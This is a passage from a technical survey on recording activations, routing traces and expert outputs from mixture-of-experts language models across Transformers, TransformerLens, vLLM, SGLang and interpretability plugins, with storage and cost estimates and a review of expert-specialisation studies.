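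Activations are harder to reach than model weights. A PyTorch hook runs when the program calls the module it is attached to, and Transformers, which is built on PyTorch, calls a single module for all the experts in a layer. According to vLLM, whose replacement for that module has to accept the same inputs, the call passes in the token vectors, the numbers of the selected experts and their routing weights. A hook on the input therefore captures the layer's routing trace, including the routing weights the model used. A hook on the output captures only the experts' combined result, because each expert's own output exists only inside the call, where no hook can reach it.

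### Why the slow loop is useful

Transformers can do the computation inside that call in several ways, known as experts backends. The Hugging Face post described three in February 2026.

The simplest backend, eager, loops over the experts that at least one token has selected, gathers each expert's tokens and applies its matrices to them. The batched_mm backend instead copies the selected experts' weights for every token and does all the multiplications at once. This is fast for a few tokens but uses a lot of memory. In gpt-oss-20b, the copied W_gate and W_up matrices take about 133 megabytes per token at 16 bits, so a 1,000-token text would need 133 gigabytes for one step of one layer. The grouped_mm backend avoids the copies by sorting the tokens by expert and multiplying each group by its expert's matrices in a single operation, which suits long texts.

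Eager suits inspection because it handles one expert at a time in ordinary Python. A user can switch backends without reloading the model, but the weights stay packed, so the experts still don't have their own modules. A researcher can instead copy the loop and add a line that saves each expert's number, token positions and output. The positions are needed to match the saved rows to the text, because each expert receives only some of the tokens.

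Users can install such a modified loop cleanly in two ways. They can add their own backend through the same interface as the built-in ones, according to Hugging Face's *Experts backends*. They can also replace a whole class, such as Qwen2MoeExperts, with their own version. Hugging Face recommends giving the exact class name, because a broad pattern can also match an outer class that contains the intended one, and replacing both breaks the model.

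Eager is also faster than its reputation suggests. Hugging Face describes its speed on GPUs as a reasonable baseline, and on CPUs it is faster than batched_mm. A researcher capturing data from a few thousand texts will probably lose less time to the loop than to debugging a faster alternative.

The faster backends have become harder to inspect since February. The documentation for Transformers 5.12.0 lists six backends, and the three new ones rely on specialised GPU code. One of them, deepgemm_megamoe, uses a single GPU program to send tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts, apply all three matrices and combine the results, so Python code never receives the intermediate values.

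When grouped_mm is selected on a GPU, Transformers uses it to process the prompt, then switches to batched_mm to generate the answer. A researcher who has modified only the grouped_mm function will record only the prompt. Other software can also bypass a modified backend. *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, from the training framework VeOmni, describes how VeOmni replaces the experts' computation with a call to its own routine. Code added to a Transformers backend may therefore never run there.

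Hugging Face's *[Doc] MoE routing capture and replay recipe* shows how to record the experts a model selects and force the same selection in a later run. This is useful for steering, because adding a vector can change which experts the model selects. Comparing a steered run with free routing to one that uses the routing recorded without steering shows how much of the effect depends on that change. Hugging Face first built the feature into its model code, then withdrew it and published these instructions instead, so users have to add the code themselves.

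### What the interpretability libraries add

TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, gives hooks the same names across different models. Until version 3.0, its developers rewrote each supported model in the library's own code, which took a lot of work, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. On 17 April 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced TransformerBridge, which instead loads the real Hugging Face model and attaches the standard hooks to it, with one adapter for each architecture. The release supports 48 architectures.

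Using the real model also means keeping its packed experts. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.moe module* lists hooks in the MoE component, MoEBridge, for the layer's input, its output and the router scores, but none for individual experts. The Qwen3 adapter also can't wrap a model that mixes MoE layers with dense ones, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_moe module*.

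Support for the largest models is less certain than a library's list of architectures suggests. Larson's release could not yet spread a model over several GPUs. According to the project's change log, TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, the developers have since added this, along with adapters for MiniMax M2, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash. They tested these adapters on tiny versions of the models, and the MiniMax and Qwen3.5 outputs matched the originals exactly. The full-size models are still listed as unverified because testing them needs bigger hardware. An exact match on a tiny model is good evidence that the adapter connects the parts correctly, but little evidence that a full-size model will run without trouble, which is most likely to come from memory, the use of several GPUs or quantised weights.

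According to the same log, the developers found a bug while writing the GLM adapter. A component that recomputes attention did not apply a setting for how the model encodes word order, so its results differed slightly from the model's own. DeepSeek-V3 uses the same setting by default. The existing DeepSeek tests needed no change after the fix, so they probably could not detect the error.

The table compares what researchers can reach with TransformerLens, with Transformers alone and with vLLM.

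| What to reach | Transformers 5.12.0 | TransformerLens 3.0 and later (from April 2026) | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | hook on a layer | ready-made hook | add-on such as vLLM-Lens |
| Router scores | hook on the router | ready-made hook | not in its routing record |
| Selected expert numbers | input to the experts module | same input, in the wrapped model | ready-made record |
| One expert's output or neurons | modified eager loop | no ready-made hook | changes to vLLM's code |
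| Gradients | yes, if the weight format allows | same as Transformers | no, built for inference |
| Interventions | hooks, routing replay | hooks | add-on such as vLLM-Lens |

NDIF's users write their experiments in NNsight, a library that reads and changes the inputs and outputs of a PyTorch model's modules. Using it on a Transformers model presents the same problem, because individual experts don't have their own modules. SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs), works on the activations at a chosen hook point. These can come from the residual stream or the output of a whole MoE layer, but to train an SAE on one expert, researchers have to supply that expert's activations themselves.

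vLLM is the only one of these that records routing as a standard feature. vLLM's *routed experts replay* describes how it copies the selected expert numbers as the model runs, even when one fused GPU operation handles the whole layer. Some servers speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and discarding wrong guesses, and vLLM removes the discarded tokens from the record. The record contains expert numbers but not weights, so it is enough to count how often each expert runs but not how much it contributes.

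With any of these libraries, a researcher can get the outputs of single experts by saving the vector that enters the MoE layer, together with the expert numbers, and computing the outputs later from the weight files. This works because an expert's output depends only on its weights and its input. It also saves space, since the input in gpt-oss-20b has 2,880 numbers per token, while the outputs of four experts have 11,520. The saved vector has to be the one the experts receive, after the layer has rescaled it, because the residual stream before that step gives the wrong outputs.

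### Faults that raise no error

MoE layers often return a tuple, usually the layer's output followed by the router scores, where a dense block returns a single tensor. Researchers commonly get the output by taking the first item of whatever the layer returns. If another model or version returns a plain tensor, the same code keeps only the first text in the batch and discards the rest without raising an error.

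According to the TransformerLens change log, Transformers 5 now returns router scores with one column per selected expert, so gpt-oss-20b has four columns instead of 32. Older code that reads column 2 as expert 2 will still run, but the column now holds the score of whichever selected expert is in that position, and that expert varies from token to token.

Recomputing the weights from the router's raw scores is risky too. *routing_capture.py*, a script for Qwen3 on Hugging Face's site, applies a softmax to all the experts' scores and then keeps the largest, so the weights it saves don't add up to one as Qwen3's do. According to a comment in the code, these weights are approximate, and users should rely only on the saved expert numbers, which show how often the router selected each expert. Reading the weights that enter the experts module avoids the problem.

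A hook on the experts module misses any shared expert, because the model computes that separately and adds its output afterwards. On some AMD GPUs, vLLM instead runs the shared expert as additional routed experts, so the running layer can contain more experts than the model's description lists.

Most models multiply an expert's output by its router weight, but vLLM's *cpu fused moe* includes an option to multiply the input instead. The results differ because experts are not linear. For example, suppose a gated expert works on single numbers, with all its matrices equal to 1 and ReLU as its activation function. For an input of 2, it returns 2 × 2 = 4. Applying a router weight of 0.5 to the output gives 2, while applying it to the input reduces the input to 1, so the expert returns 1. The vLLM function also has settings for rescaling the selected weights, multiplying them by a constant and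 adding a selection bias, and code that recomputes a layer has to match the model's setting for each.

Identifying a neuron requires its expert number as well as its layer and neuron numbers. In gpt-oss-20b, "layer 10, neuron 512" could mean any of 32 unrelated neurons, one in each expert. The fast backends process the tokens of many experts together, so a researcher who saves the intermediate values and averages column 512 mixes all 32 neurons. Expert numbers can also be ambiguous, because Transformers renumbers the experts on each GPU when it spreads them over several. With gpt-oss-20b on four GPUs, expert 10 becomes number 2 on the second GPU.

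Quantised weights can allow a model to run but block the gradients that some interpretability methods need. Hugging Face's documentation shows how to convert DeepSeek-V3's 8-bit weights to 16 bits while loading them, which takes twice the memory. This conversion may become less necessary. According to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 5.22.0 of Transformers, from October 2026, lets users train small added components on top of 8-bit weights, which requires gradients to pass through those weights. However, the choice of experts has no ordinary gradient at any precision.

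A few models carry several parallel residual streams. For one such design, AltUp, the general input and output hooks in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* return all the streams together, while separate hooks return only the active one.

Even correct code can give slightly different results from the original model. Rounding errors are normally harmless, but if two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one runs. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in tests on Mixtral at 16-bit precision, the errors in the model's final scores had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It suggests using higher precision or skipping the optional step in which TransformerLens rewrites the weights into a more convenient form. Since version 3.0, the library skips this step by default.

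### Rebuilding a layer's output

A short test catches most of these faults before they reach an analysis. The researcher rebuilds the output of an MoE layer from its recorded parts and compares it with the output that the model produced:

ŷ = S(x) + Σ g_i · E_i(x)

Here ŷ is the rebuilt output, S(x) is the output of any shared expert, and the sum runs over the selected experts, using their recorded weights g_i. If the model applies the weights to the experts' inputs instead of their outputs, each term in the sum is E_i(g_i · x). The error is the norm of ŷ − y divided by the norm of y, where y is the true output.

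Suppose a layer works on two-dimensional vectors and sends a token to experts 3 and 7. The router gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and their outputs are (2, −1) and (0, 4). The shared expert's output is (0.5, 0.5). The routed experts contribute 0.75 × (2, −1) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (1.5, 0.25), and adding the shared expert's output gives (2, 0.75). A hook on the whole MoE layer should record the same vector. The next table shows what happens to this example when something goes wrong.

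| Case (invented numbers) | Rebuilt output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | (2.00, 0.75) | 0% |
| Shared expert left out | (1.50, 0.25) | 33% |
| Weights swapped between experts 3 and 7 | (1.00, 3.25) | 126% |
| Weights not rescaled (0.45 and 0.15) | (1.40, 0.65) | 28% |

The pattern of the error is more useful than its size for finding the cause. If the difference equals the shared expert's output on every token, the code has left out the shared expert. If the weights need rescaling, the routed part is too small by the same factor in both coordinates, 0.6 in this case, and the factor changes from token to token. A factor that stays the same across tokens suggests that the code has left out the model's scaling constant.

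In a real model, the error will not be exactly zero, because the usual 16-bit format rounds each number to within about 0.4% and these errors accumulate over thousands of additions. If rounding is the cause, repeating the test at 32 bits should make the error almost vanish. The test should use the recorded expert numbers, because running the router again could pick a different expert where two scores are nearly equal, causing a large error unrelated to the hook.

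Checking that the weighted expert outputs add up to the layer's output doesn't catch mislabeled experts, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If the code swaps the labels of experts 3 and 7 but keeps each output with its own weight, the rebuilt vector is still correct, but every later statement about expert 7 is about the wrong expert. Computing the expert outputs from the original weight files prevents this error, because the files name each expert. It also keeps the two sides of the comparison independent. If the modified loop supplies both the parts and the output they are checked against, the test can pass when both are wrong.

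The test takes little enough compute to run on several layers, including the first and last MoE layers. It can also run on both prompts and generated tokens, which matters because Transformers may use different backends for the two. It should use enough text for every expert to run at least once.

Hooks that change activations also need a check that the next layer receives the changed values. In the invented example, removing expert 7's contribution should change the layer's output from (2, 0.75) to (2, −0.25). If the next layer still receives (2, 0.75), the hook has edited a copy, and this bug would make expert 7 appear to have no effect.

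## Recording activations from a model spread over many GPUs

An ordinary hook is enough to record activations on a few thousand texts from a model that fits on one machine. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a trillion-parameter model takes billions of tokens, and at 100 tokens per second, processing three billion would take 347 days. Researchers who need that much data run the model on an inference server, usually vLLM or SGLang. The methods that make these servers fast also change what a hook receives.

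### What a hook receives on a server

A server handles a request in two phases. During prefill it runs the prompt's tokens through the model together, and during decode it generates the answer one token at a time. In both phases it uses continuous batching, which lets new requests join the batch as soon as there is room. The server joins the tokens of all these requests into one sequence, so a hook gets a single table with a row per token and nothing marking where one request ends and the next begins. Only the server's records show those boundaries. If prompt A has five tokens and prompt B has three, rows 0 to 4 belong to A and rows 5 to 7 to B.

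Chunked prefill splits long prompts into pieces to limit memory use. With pieces of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token document goes through the model in three passes, and row 0 of the last pass holds token 8,192. A program that treats that row as token 0 attaches the activation to the wrong word. Servers may also use prefix caching, which keeps the attention data of prompts they have already processed. If a thousand requests open with the same instructions, the server may run those instructions through the model only once, and the other 999 requests produce no activations for them. Turning off prefix caching during capture slows processing somewhat but prevents these missing activations.

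A trillion-parameter model needs several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices between them, so each GPU computes a partial output vector, and an operation called an all-reduce adds these vectors. Suppose the correct output is (2, 0.75), and two GPUs compute (1.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 1.25). A hook placed before the all-reduce saves one of the partial vectors, which has the right length and looks like any other activation. After the all-reduce, both GPUs hold (2, 0.75), so hooks on both GPUs save duplicate copies.

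Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers instead. If four machines share DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, each holds about 15. A researcher who wants activations from layers 10 and 50 has to collect them from different machines and match them token by token.

Expert parallelism, which only MoE models use, causes more trouble than either of the previous two methods. Kimi K2 has 384 routed experts in a layer, so each of eight GPUs holds 48. The router picks eight experts for each token, and the server sends the token's vector to every GPU that holds one of them. If the router picked experts uniformly at random, that would be about five of the eight GPUs on average. Each GPU sorts the vectors it receives by expert and runs its experts on them. The server then adds up each token's results, weighted by the router's weights, and reuses the memory for the next layer.

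A hook inside the experts on one GPU records rows sorted by expert, from many unrelated requests, and misses the activations of experts on other GPUs that processed the same tokens. To reassemble one token's expert data, a researcher has to save both the activations and the sort order on every GPU before the next layer overwrites them. *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* describes the Transformers library's simpler scheme, in which each GPU skips the experts it doesn't hold and an all-reduce adds up the partial outputs. In this scheme, a hook on one GPU gets a sum over only that GPU's experts.

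To balance load, a server may place copies of its busier experts on several GPUs. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes methods for dividing tokens between such copies. The documentation for Modular's inference software describes a router that replaces each selected expert's number with the number of a physical copy. A routing trace recorded after that step could list one expert under several numbers, and a researcher would need the conversion table to merge those entries.

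Even the layout of the list of selected experts depends on how the server divides requests and tokens among its GPUs. The vLLM code that records routing distinguishes four layouts. In one, the list covers the tokens of every group of GPUs, and the code has to extract its own group's share. In another, each GPU has only a fraction of the tokens plus some padding, so the GPUs must exchange their lists first. If the number of rows in the list matches none of the four layouts, the program stops with an error instead of saving the wrong rows.

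CUDA graphs can also stop a Python hook from recording activations. A GPU runs a model as a long series of short programs, and starting each one from the CPU takes time. *DeltaServe* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models while they serve users, explains that a CUDA graph records the series once and replays it with a single command. The hook runs while the server records the graph but not when it replays it. vLLM's first method of recording routing had this problem and could return stale data from an earlier run. Replay also needs tensors of a fixed size, so servers add dummy tokens to fill the batch. *CoRun* (2026) gives the example of a batch with 31 real tokens and one dummy. A capture program has to discard the dummy token's row.

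| Server method | Effect on captured activations | Where the difficulty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous batching | mixes several texts in one tensor | serving many requests |
| Chunked prefill | splits one text over several passes | serving long prompts |
| Prefix caching | leaves out tokens processed earlier | serving repeated prompts |
| CUDA graphs | skip Python hooks on replay | speed |
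| Tensor parallelism | gives partial vectors or duplicates | model size |
| Pipeline parallelism | puts layers on different machines | model size |
| Expert parallelism | scatters and reorders expert data | MoE design |
| Copies of busy experts | give one expert several numbers | MoE design |

Serving a dense model of the same size would involve all of these difficulties except the last two, which end when the server combines the experts' outputs. Once the GPUs have added the combined output to the residual stream, the token's whole vector is on one GPU again, in the same form as in a dense model.

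According to *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, vLLM keeps the latest block's output and the rest of the residual stream in separate tensors, so a hook has to add them to get that vector. Sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) takes only the first item that a vLLM layer returns. If the layer returns the two tensors separately, this would save only the latest block's output. A probe trained on such vectors might still work, but a probe trained on the full residual stream in Transformers would probably fail on them. The same code saves only the last row of the table, which is correct for one prompt at a time but drops all the other prompts in a larger batch.

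### Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire needed activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Kimi K2, to train SAEs. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how its engineers collected them by modifying a copy of SGLang, which they judged would need changes in fewer places than vLLM.

Two decisions simplified the work. The engineers prepared all the texts in advance, including the model's own answers, and ran them through the model as prompts. This gave them activations for the answers without generating them again, so the server never entered the slow decode phase. CUDA graphs help mainly in decode, so the engineers left out support for them. They also captured the residual stream only after the model's eight GPUs had combined the layer's output. Each vector was complete at that point, so no code had to assemble it from pieces.

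The engineers then had to move the vectors off the GPU without making the model wait. Their program does this in three steps:

1. During the forward pass, it copies each activation tensor to a reserved area of the same GPU's memory, which is fast. It also adds a short record to a queue, giving the tensor's location, its source and a signal that shows when the copy is complete.
2. A separate CPU thread waits for that signal and copies the tensor to a fixed region of main memory, while the GPUs carry on with the next tokens.
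3. Another CPU thread splits the tensor into its original texts, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

Splitting the batch requires the most knowledge of SGLang. The writer uses the server's metadata to separate the texts in a batch, then adds each chunk's offset to recover each token's position in its document. It labels every piece with a sequence number, token offset and chunk number so that later programs can join the pieces. Some of SGLang's metadata fields, including the one for sequence lengths, change meaning between prefill and decode, so code written for one phase can mislabel data from the other.

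The run saved one layer's activations for three billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token, which take up 14.3 kilobytes at two bytes each, so compression reduced the size by only about a quarter.

Goodfire reports 14,000 tokens per second on one machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, three billion tokens would take 59.5 hours on one machine or about six hours on ten, which matches the company's figure. Either way, the run would use about 476 GPU-hours and cost roughly $2,600 if the GPUs were H200s at the October 2026 price of $5.40 per GPU-hour. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken nearly a week on the same ten machines, which implies about 500 tokens per second per machine.

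Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so processing 14,000 tokens per second uses about 11% of the compute that eight H200s can provide at 16-bit precision. Budgets that assume 30% utilization are therefore too optimistic for a job like this. Goodfire doesn't report the server's speed with capture turned off, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from saving activations.

Copying one vector per token at 14,000 tokens per second transfers 0.2 gigabytes per second, a tiny fraction of the roughly 60 that the connection between a GPU and main memory can carry. The three-step design matters because it keeps the GPUs from stopping for each copy. Goodfire later used the same modified server to steer the model while it was reasoning, since the code that finds a token's residual stream can also change it.

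### vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a plugin for the inference server vLLM. Alan Cooney developed the plugin, vLLM-Lens, which installs as an ordinary Python package and needs no changes to vLLM's code. Teams therefore don't have to maintain their own version of the server, which few can do.

A user can list in each request the layers whose activations should be saved. According to its package page, *vLLM-lens*, the plugin attaches hooks to the model if they aren't there yet. On each forward pass, it reads two lists from vLLM's metadata, one giving the row where each request starts and the other naming the requests. In the example with prompts A and B, it would find that B starts at row 5 and save rows 5 to 7 for B alone. The same batch can therefore include one request with activation saving, another with steering and a third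 with neither.

With tensor parallelism, every GPU in the group has the same residual stream after the all-reduce, so the plugin saves it from only one of them. Steering has to run on all of them, because each GPU uses its own copy of the residual stream in the next layer. The plugin losslessly compresses the saved activations, keeps them in main memory until the answer is complete, and returns them with the text. It also drops activations for tokens that vLLM processed beyond the end of the answer.

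vLLM-Lens works inside Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, so an auditor can question a model and run probes on its activations at the same time. Previously, a common method was to generate answers with vLLM and then process them again in Transformers. The price is flexibility. The plugin reads and changes only the residual stream, and a user who wants router scores or expert outputs has to add those hooks to its source code.

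vLLM-Lens's developers compared its speed with that of other libraries on OPT-30B, an old dense model from Meta. Each library generated 1,000 answers and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight running on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without activation capture.

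These ratios have several caveats, most of which the developers acknowledge. They ran the test on the cluster where they had tuned vLLM-Lens, which may have favoured it. They used the other libraries' default settings, apart from looking for a batch size that fit in memory. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. However, the developers expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in real audits, where different requests need different operations. The test also used a dense model on a single GPU, so it provides little evidence about the overhead of capture under expert parallelism.

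Their other benchmark ran three lie-detection probes on much larger models, using 371 role-playing samples and a cluster of machines with four H100s each. The last column of the table is the reported time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Model | Type | Total parameters | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | dense | 27B | 2 | 1:58 | 3.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | MoE | 120B | 4 | 1:56 | 7.7 |
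| DeepSeek-V3.2 | MoE | 671B | 16 | 3:22 | 53.9 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | MoE | 745B | 20 | 5:43 | 114.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | MoE | 1,000B | 16 | 4:26 | 70.9 |

At $4.50 per H100-hour, the evaluation costs about 29 cents on Gemma, $5.30 on Kimi K2.5 and $8.60 on GLM-5. An auditor can afford to repeat it many times once the model is running.

The elapsed times understate how much GPU time the large models need. Kimi K2.5 took a little over twice as long as Gemma but used 18 times as much GPU time. Almost none of the difference comes from computation, because Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, not many more than Gemma's 27 billion. Most of it comes from having to keep a trillion parameters in memory across 16 GPUs. With only 371 samples, those GPUs probably spent much of their time waiting, and a larger job should narrow the gap. The developers don't break down the times, so it isn't clear whether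 the times include loading the weights, or why GLM-5 took longer than the larger Kimi K2.5.

### Capturing activations without slowing the server

Goodfire could do without CUDA graphs because it processed prepared text. A monitor that reads activations while a model answers users must also work during the decode phase, where ordinary hooks slow generation considerably. *OrigaMI* (2026), which describes a server designed for interpretability, measured the delay between generated tokens while steering a single layer. The average delay grew by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens, both of which need the CPU to launch each GPU operation individually.

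Several newer tools include the copying in the recorded graph. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, DMI-Lib, which also moves data off the GPU in the background, much as Goodfire's program does. With seven capture points in every layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time, while ordinary PyTorch hooks added 34% to 60%. The models in this comparison were dense and had at most 14 billion parameters.

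DMI-Lib's design should in principle extend to expert parallelism. Each GPU saves the data it holds and labels it with its place in the system, and a program later joins the records. However, Yu and colleagues measured multi-GPU speed with tensor parallelism on the dense Qwen3-14B, a much easier case because no tokens move between GPUs.

Background copying is also limited by the bandwidth between GPU and main memory. When Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 capture points during prefill, the copying exceeded that bandwidth, and the job took about seven to eight times as long as without capture. A small set of capture points added 13% to 32% to the running time. DMI-Lib can skip some requests instead of slowing down, but an auditor who chooses this setting has to check that the skipped requests were not the interesting ones.

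IBM's vLLM Hook shows how quickly such comparisons go out of date. Yu and colleagues found that an early version took 152 to 252 milliseconds to produce the first token, compared with 12 to 34 for plain vLLM. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that builds capture into the CUDA graphs by default. Its ready-made components save hidden states and attention data and apply steering, but none captures data from routers or experts.

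vLLM also has its own way of saving a layer's activations. On servers that guess tokens ahead, a small draft model often makes the guesses from the large model's activations. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains how vLLM since version 0.18.0 can run a dummy draft model that guesses nothing and only stores what it receives. vLLM manages the stored activations with the same system as its attention data, which takes care of most of the bookkeeping. The feature supports tensor parallelism on a single machine. It saved only prompt tokens at first, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* now lists an option for generated tokens and says users must turn off chunked prefill. For a model that fits on one machine, this is probably the simplest way to get residual-stream data without modifying the server.

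In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) applied the logit lens to models split over four GPUs. Their program saves each new token's vectors during a single generation pass and converts them to word predictions afterwards. It was up to 41 times as fast as a method that runs the layers again for every token. They tested it on five dense models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. It should work on an MoE model's residual stream, but it would not separate the experts because it saves the feed-forward block's output as a whole.

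### Expert numbers from vLLM and SGLang

Routing data is the only MoE data that the main servers now return on request. They return it for reinforcement learning, but interpretability researchers can use it too. In reinforcement learning, a server generates answers and a separate program trains the model on them. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* explains that two correct implementations of a router can pick different experts for the same token, so the trainer may update a slightly different computation from the one that produced the answer. If the server returns the expert numbers, the trainer can use the same experts. NVIDIA notes that dense models don't need this.

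Recording the selected experts in vLLM requires version 0.14.0 or later, according to *Router Replay (R2/R3)* in the documentation for the Swift training framework. Each MoE layer writes the selected experts' numbers to a fixed place in GPU memory, and the server copies them out while the next pass runs. The write is part of the CUDA graph, so it slows the server little. The vLLM project reports about 2% lower throughput with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, and no change in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems.

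The routing record can have gaps. If the server interrupts a request and resumes it later, the documented version returns no routing for that request and gives no other warning. It marks tokens from the prefix cache with −1, which Python treats as the index of the last item in a list, so code that doesn't check for −1 would assign those tokens to the last expert. Newer vLLM code stores routing alongside the cached attention data and can recover it for tokens from both interrupted requests and the prefix cache. But it fills unused places with zeros, and 0 is also the number of a real expert. A short check can catch this by looking for rows that list expert 0 eight times, which can't be genuine because a router picks eight different experts.

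The documented version also cannot record routing under pipeline parallelism, although it supports tensor parallelism across machines. This matters for the largest models because the vLLM-Lens benchmark used pipeline parallelism for all three models that needed more than one machine. A team may have to choose a different layout to get residual vectors and expert numbers from the same run.

SGLang offers a similar option. It returns the expert numbers as one encoded list, which the user has to reshape by token, layer and choice. The list omits the last token of an answer because the model never processes it. A user can also request routing from a given position, which avoids resending the routing for the early part of a long conversation at every turn. Like vLLM, SGLang returns expert numbers without their weights.

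### What to save

DeepSeek-V3's published configuration gives realistic sizes for each kind of data. At 16 bits per number, a residual stream vector of 7,168 numbers takes 14,336 bytes. Each routed expert has 2,048 neurons, so the neurons of the eight selected experts take 8 × 2,048 × 2 = 32,768 bytes per layer. A full routing trace for one token records eight choices in each of 58 MoE layers, for a total of 464. Each choice takes one byte for the expert number, which is enough for 256 experts, and two for the weight, so the trace takes 464 × 3 = 1,392 bytes, or 464 bytes without the weights.

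| Data from DeepSeek-V3 | Per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Routing trace, 58 layers | 1.4 KB | 1.4 GB |
| Residual stream, one layer | 14.3 KB | 14.3 GB |
| All router scores, 58 layers | 29.7 KB | 29.7 GB |
| Neurons of the selected experts, one layer | 32.8 KB | 32.8 GB |
| Outputs of the selected experts, one layer | 115 KB | 115 GB |
| Residual stream, 61 layers | 874 KB | 874 GB |
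| Neurons of the selected experts, 58 layers | 1.9 MB | 1.9 TB |

Activations from an MoE layer are harder to collect than those from a dense layer, but they don't take more space to store. Each of DeepSeek-V3's three dense layers has 18,432 neurons, the same number as the eight routed experts and one shared expert that run for each token in an MoE layer. Storage becomes a problem only if a program also saves zeros for the experts that didn't run, which would take about a megabyte per token in every MoE layer.

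For most projects, a sensible default is to save the token numbers and positions, the routing trace for every layer, and the residual stream at two or three layers. With three layers, this takes about 44 gigabytes per million tokens. Routing accounts for only about 3% of that, and without it nobody can later find out which experts processed a puzzling token. Saving the routing weights as well requires a small change to the server's code, which is worth making if the study will measure how much each expert contributed.

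Also saving the vector that enters a layer's experts makes it possible to recompute later what those experts did. The vector takes up 14.3 kilobytes, less than half the size of the selected experts' neuron activations. All 256 routed experts of one layer take up about 11.3 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the recomputation fits on a single GPU, without a server or expert parallelism.

Researchers can also rerun the text instead of storing its activations. At Goodfire's speed and October's H200 prices, this costs about 86 cents per million tokens once the model is loaded, so keeping terabytes of neuron activations in case someone needs them is rarely worthwhile. The second run may send a few tokens to different experts, and comparing the two routing traces shows which ones.

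Capturing expert data directly from the server makes sense when a study needs the exact values that the deployed software computed, because recomputing them elsewhere can give slightly different numbers. It also takes little storage if the question concerns one known expert. An average expert in DeepSeek-V3 processes one token in 32, so its neuron activations take up only 128 megabytes per million tokens. Experiments that change an expert's output during generation already need access to the running layer, so a team that has built such an intervention can save the expert's activations with little extra work.

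## Reading routing decisions and labelling experts

The simplest way to read a routing trace is to count how often each expert handles each kind of text. Jiang and colleagues did this for Mixtral with the Pile, a public collection of text from sources such as scientific papers, program code and legal documents. If experts specialised by subject, the router would send text from each source mostly to a few experts. They found no obvious pattern of this kind and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic.

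OLMoE's developers reached nearly the opposite view. Herbst and colleagues count them among those who think experts specialise in broad domains such as biology or coding. Differences between the two models may explain part of the disagreement. Each of Mixtral's eight experts per layer handles a quarter of all tokens on average, which makes it hard for any of them to specialise. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer, and each handles an eighth of tokens on average.

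In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b with about ten million tokens from 16 of the Pile's sources. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. If GitHub supplies 10% of all tokens but 30% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 3. Most ratios were near or below 1 in the early, middle and late layers they examined, but a few experts had much higher ratios for GitHub or ArXiv.

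A flat count is hard to interpret because training pushes routers towards even use of experts, and because the sources may be the wrong categories. An expert that closes brackets would process both code and mathematics, so a count by source would not identify it.

### Single neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues started from the neurons. They wanted to know whether a single neuron in an expert matches a concept better than a single neuron in a dense layer does, and they used k-sparse probes, which see only k neurons at a time. For each neuron j, they computed

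a_j = | mean(h_j when the concept is present) − mean(h_j when it is absent) |

where h_j is the neuron's activation. They then trained a logistic regression on the k neurons with the largest a_j, for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. If one neuron predicts the concept as well as 64 do, the model has something close to a dedicated neuron for it. If the probe needs dozens, the model has spread the concept out, as superposition would predict.

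The 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (a markup language for mathematical text), 20 features of program code and ten simple properties, such as whether a token contains a digit. Most concern form, and none resembles the concepts that worry auditors, such as deception. For each concept, the team collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept. In an MoE model, each expert's probe used only the tokens the router sent to that expert. The team trained the probes on three quarters of the tokens and tested them on the rest. They probed every layer of six dense models and every expert in every layer of six MoE models, and reported the best result for each concept.

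Experts did better in all four categories, and the gap was widest at k = 1, where the best expert often scored nearly perfectly. OLMoE also beat the dense OLMo-7B. Mixtral, which has the least sparse routing of the MoE models, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing pushes neurons towards monosemanticity, and that the industry's move to sparser models is making models easier to interpret.

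However, the comparison gives MoE models many more chances to do well. The table lists the number of components the best probe could come from, and the number of tokens available to each if the router spreads them evenly.

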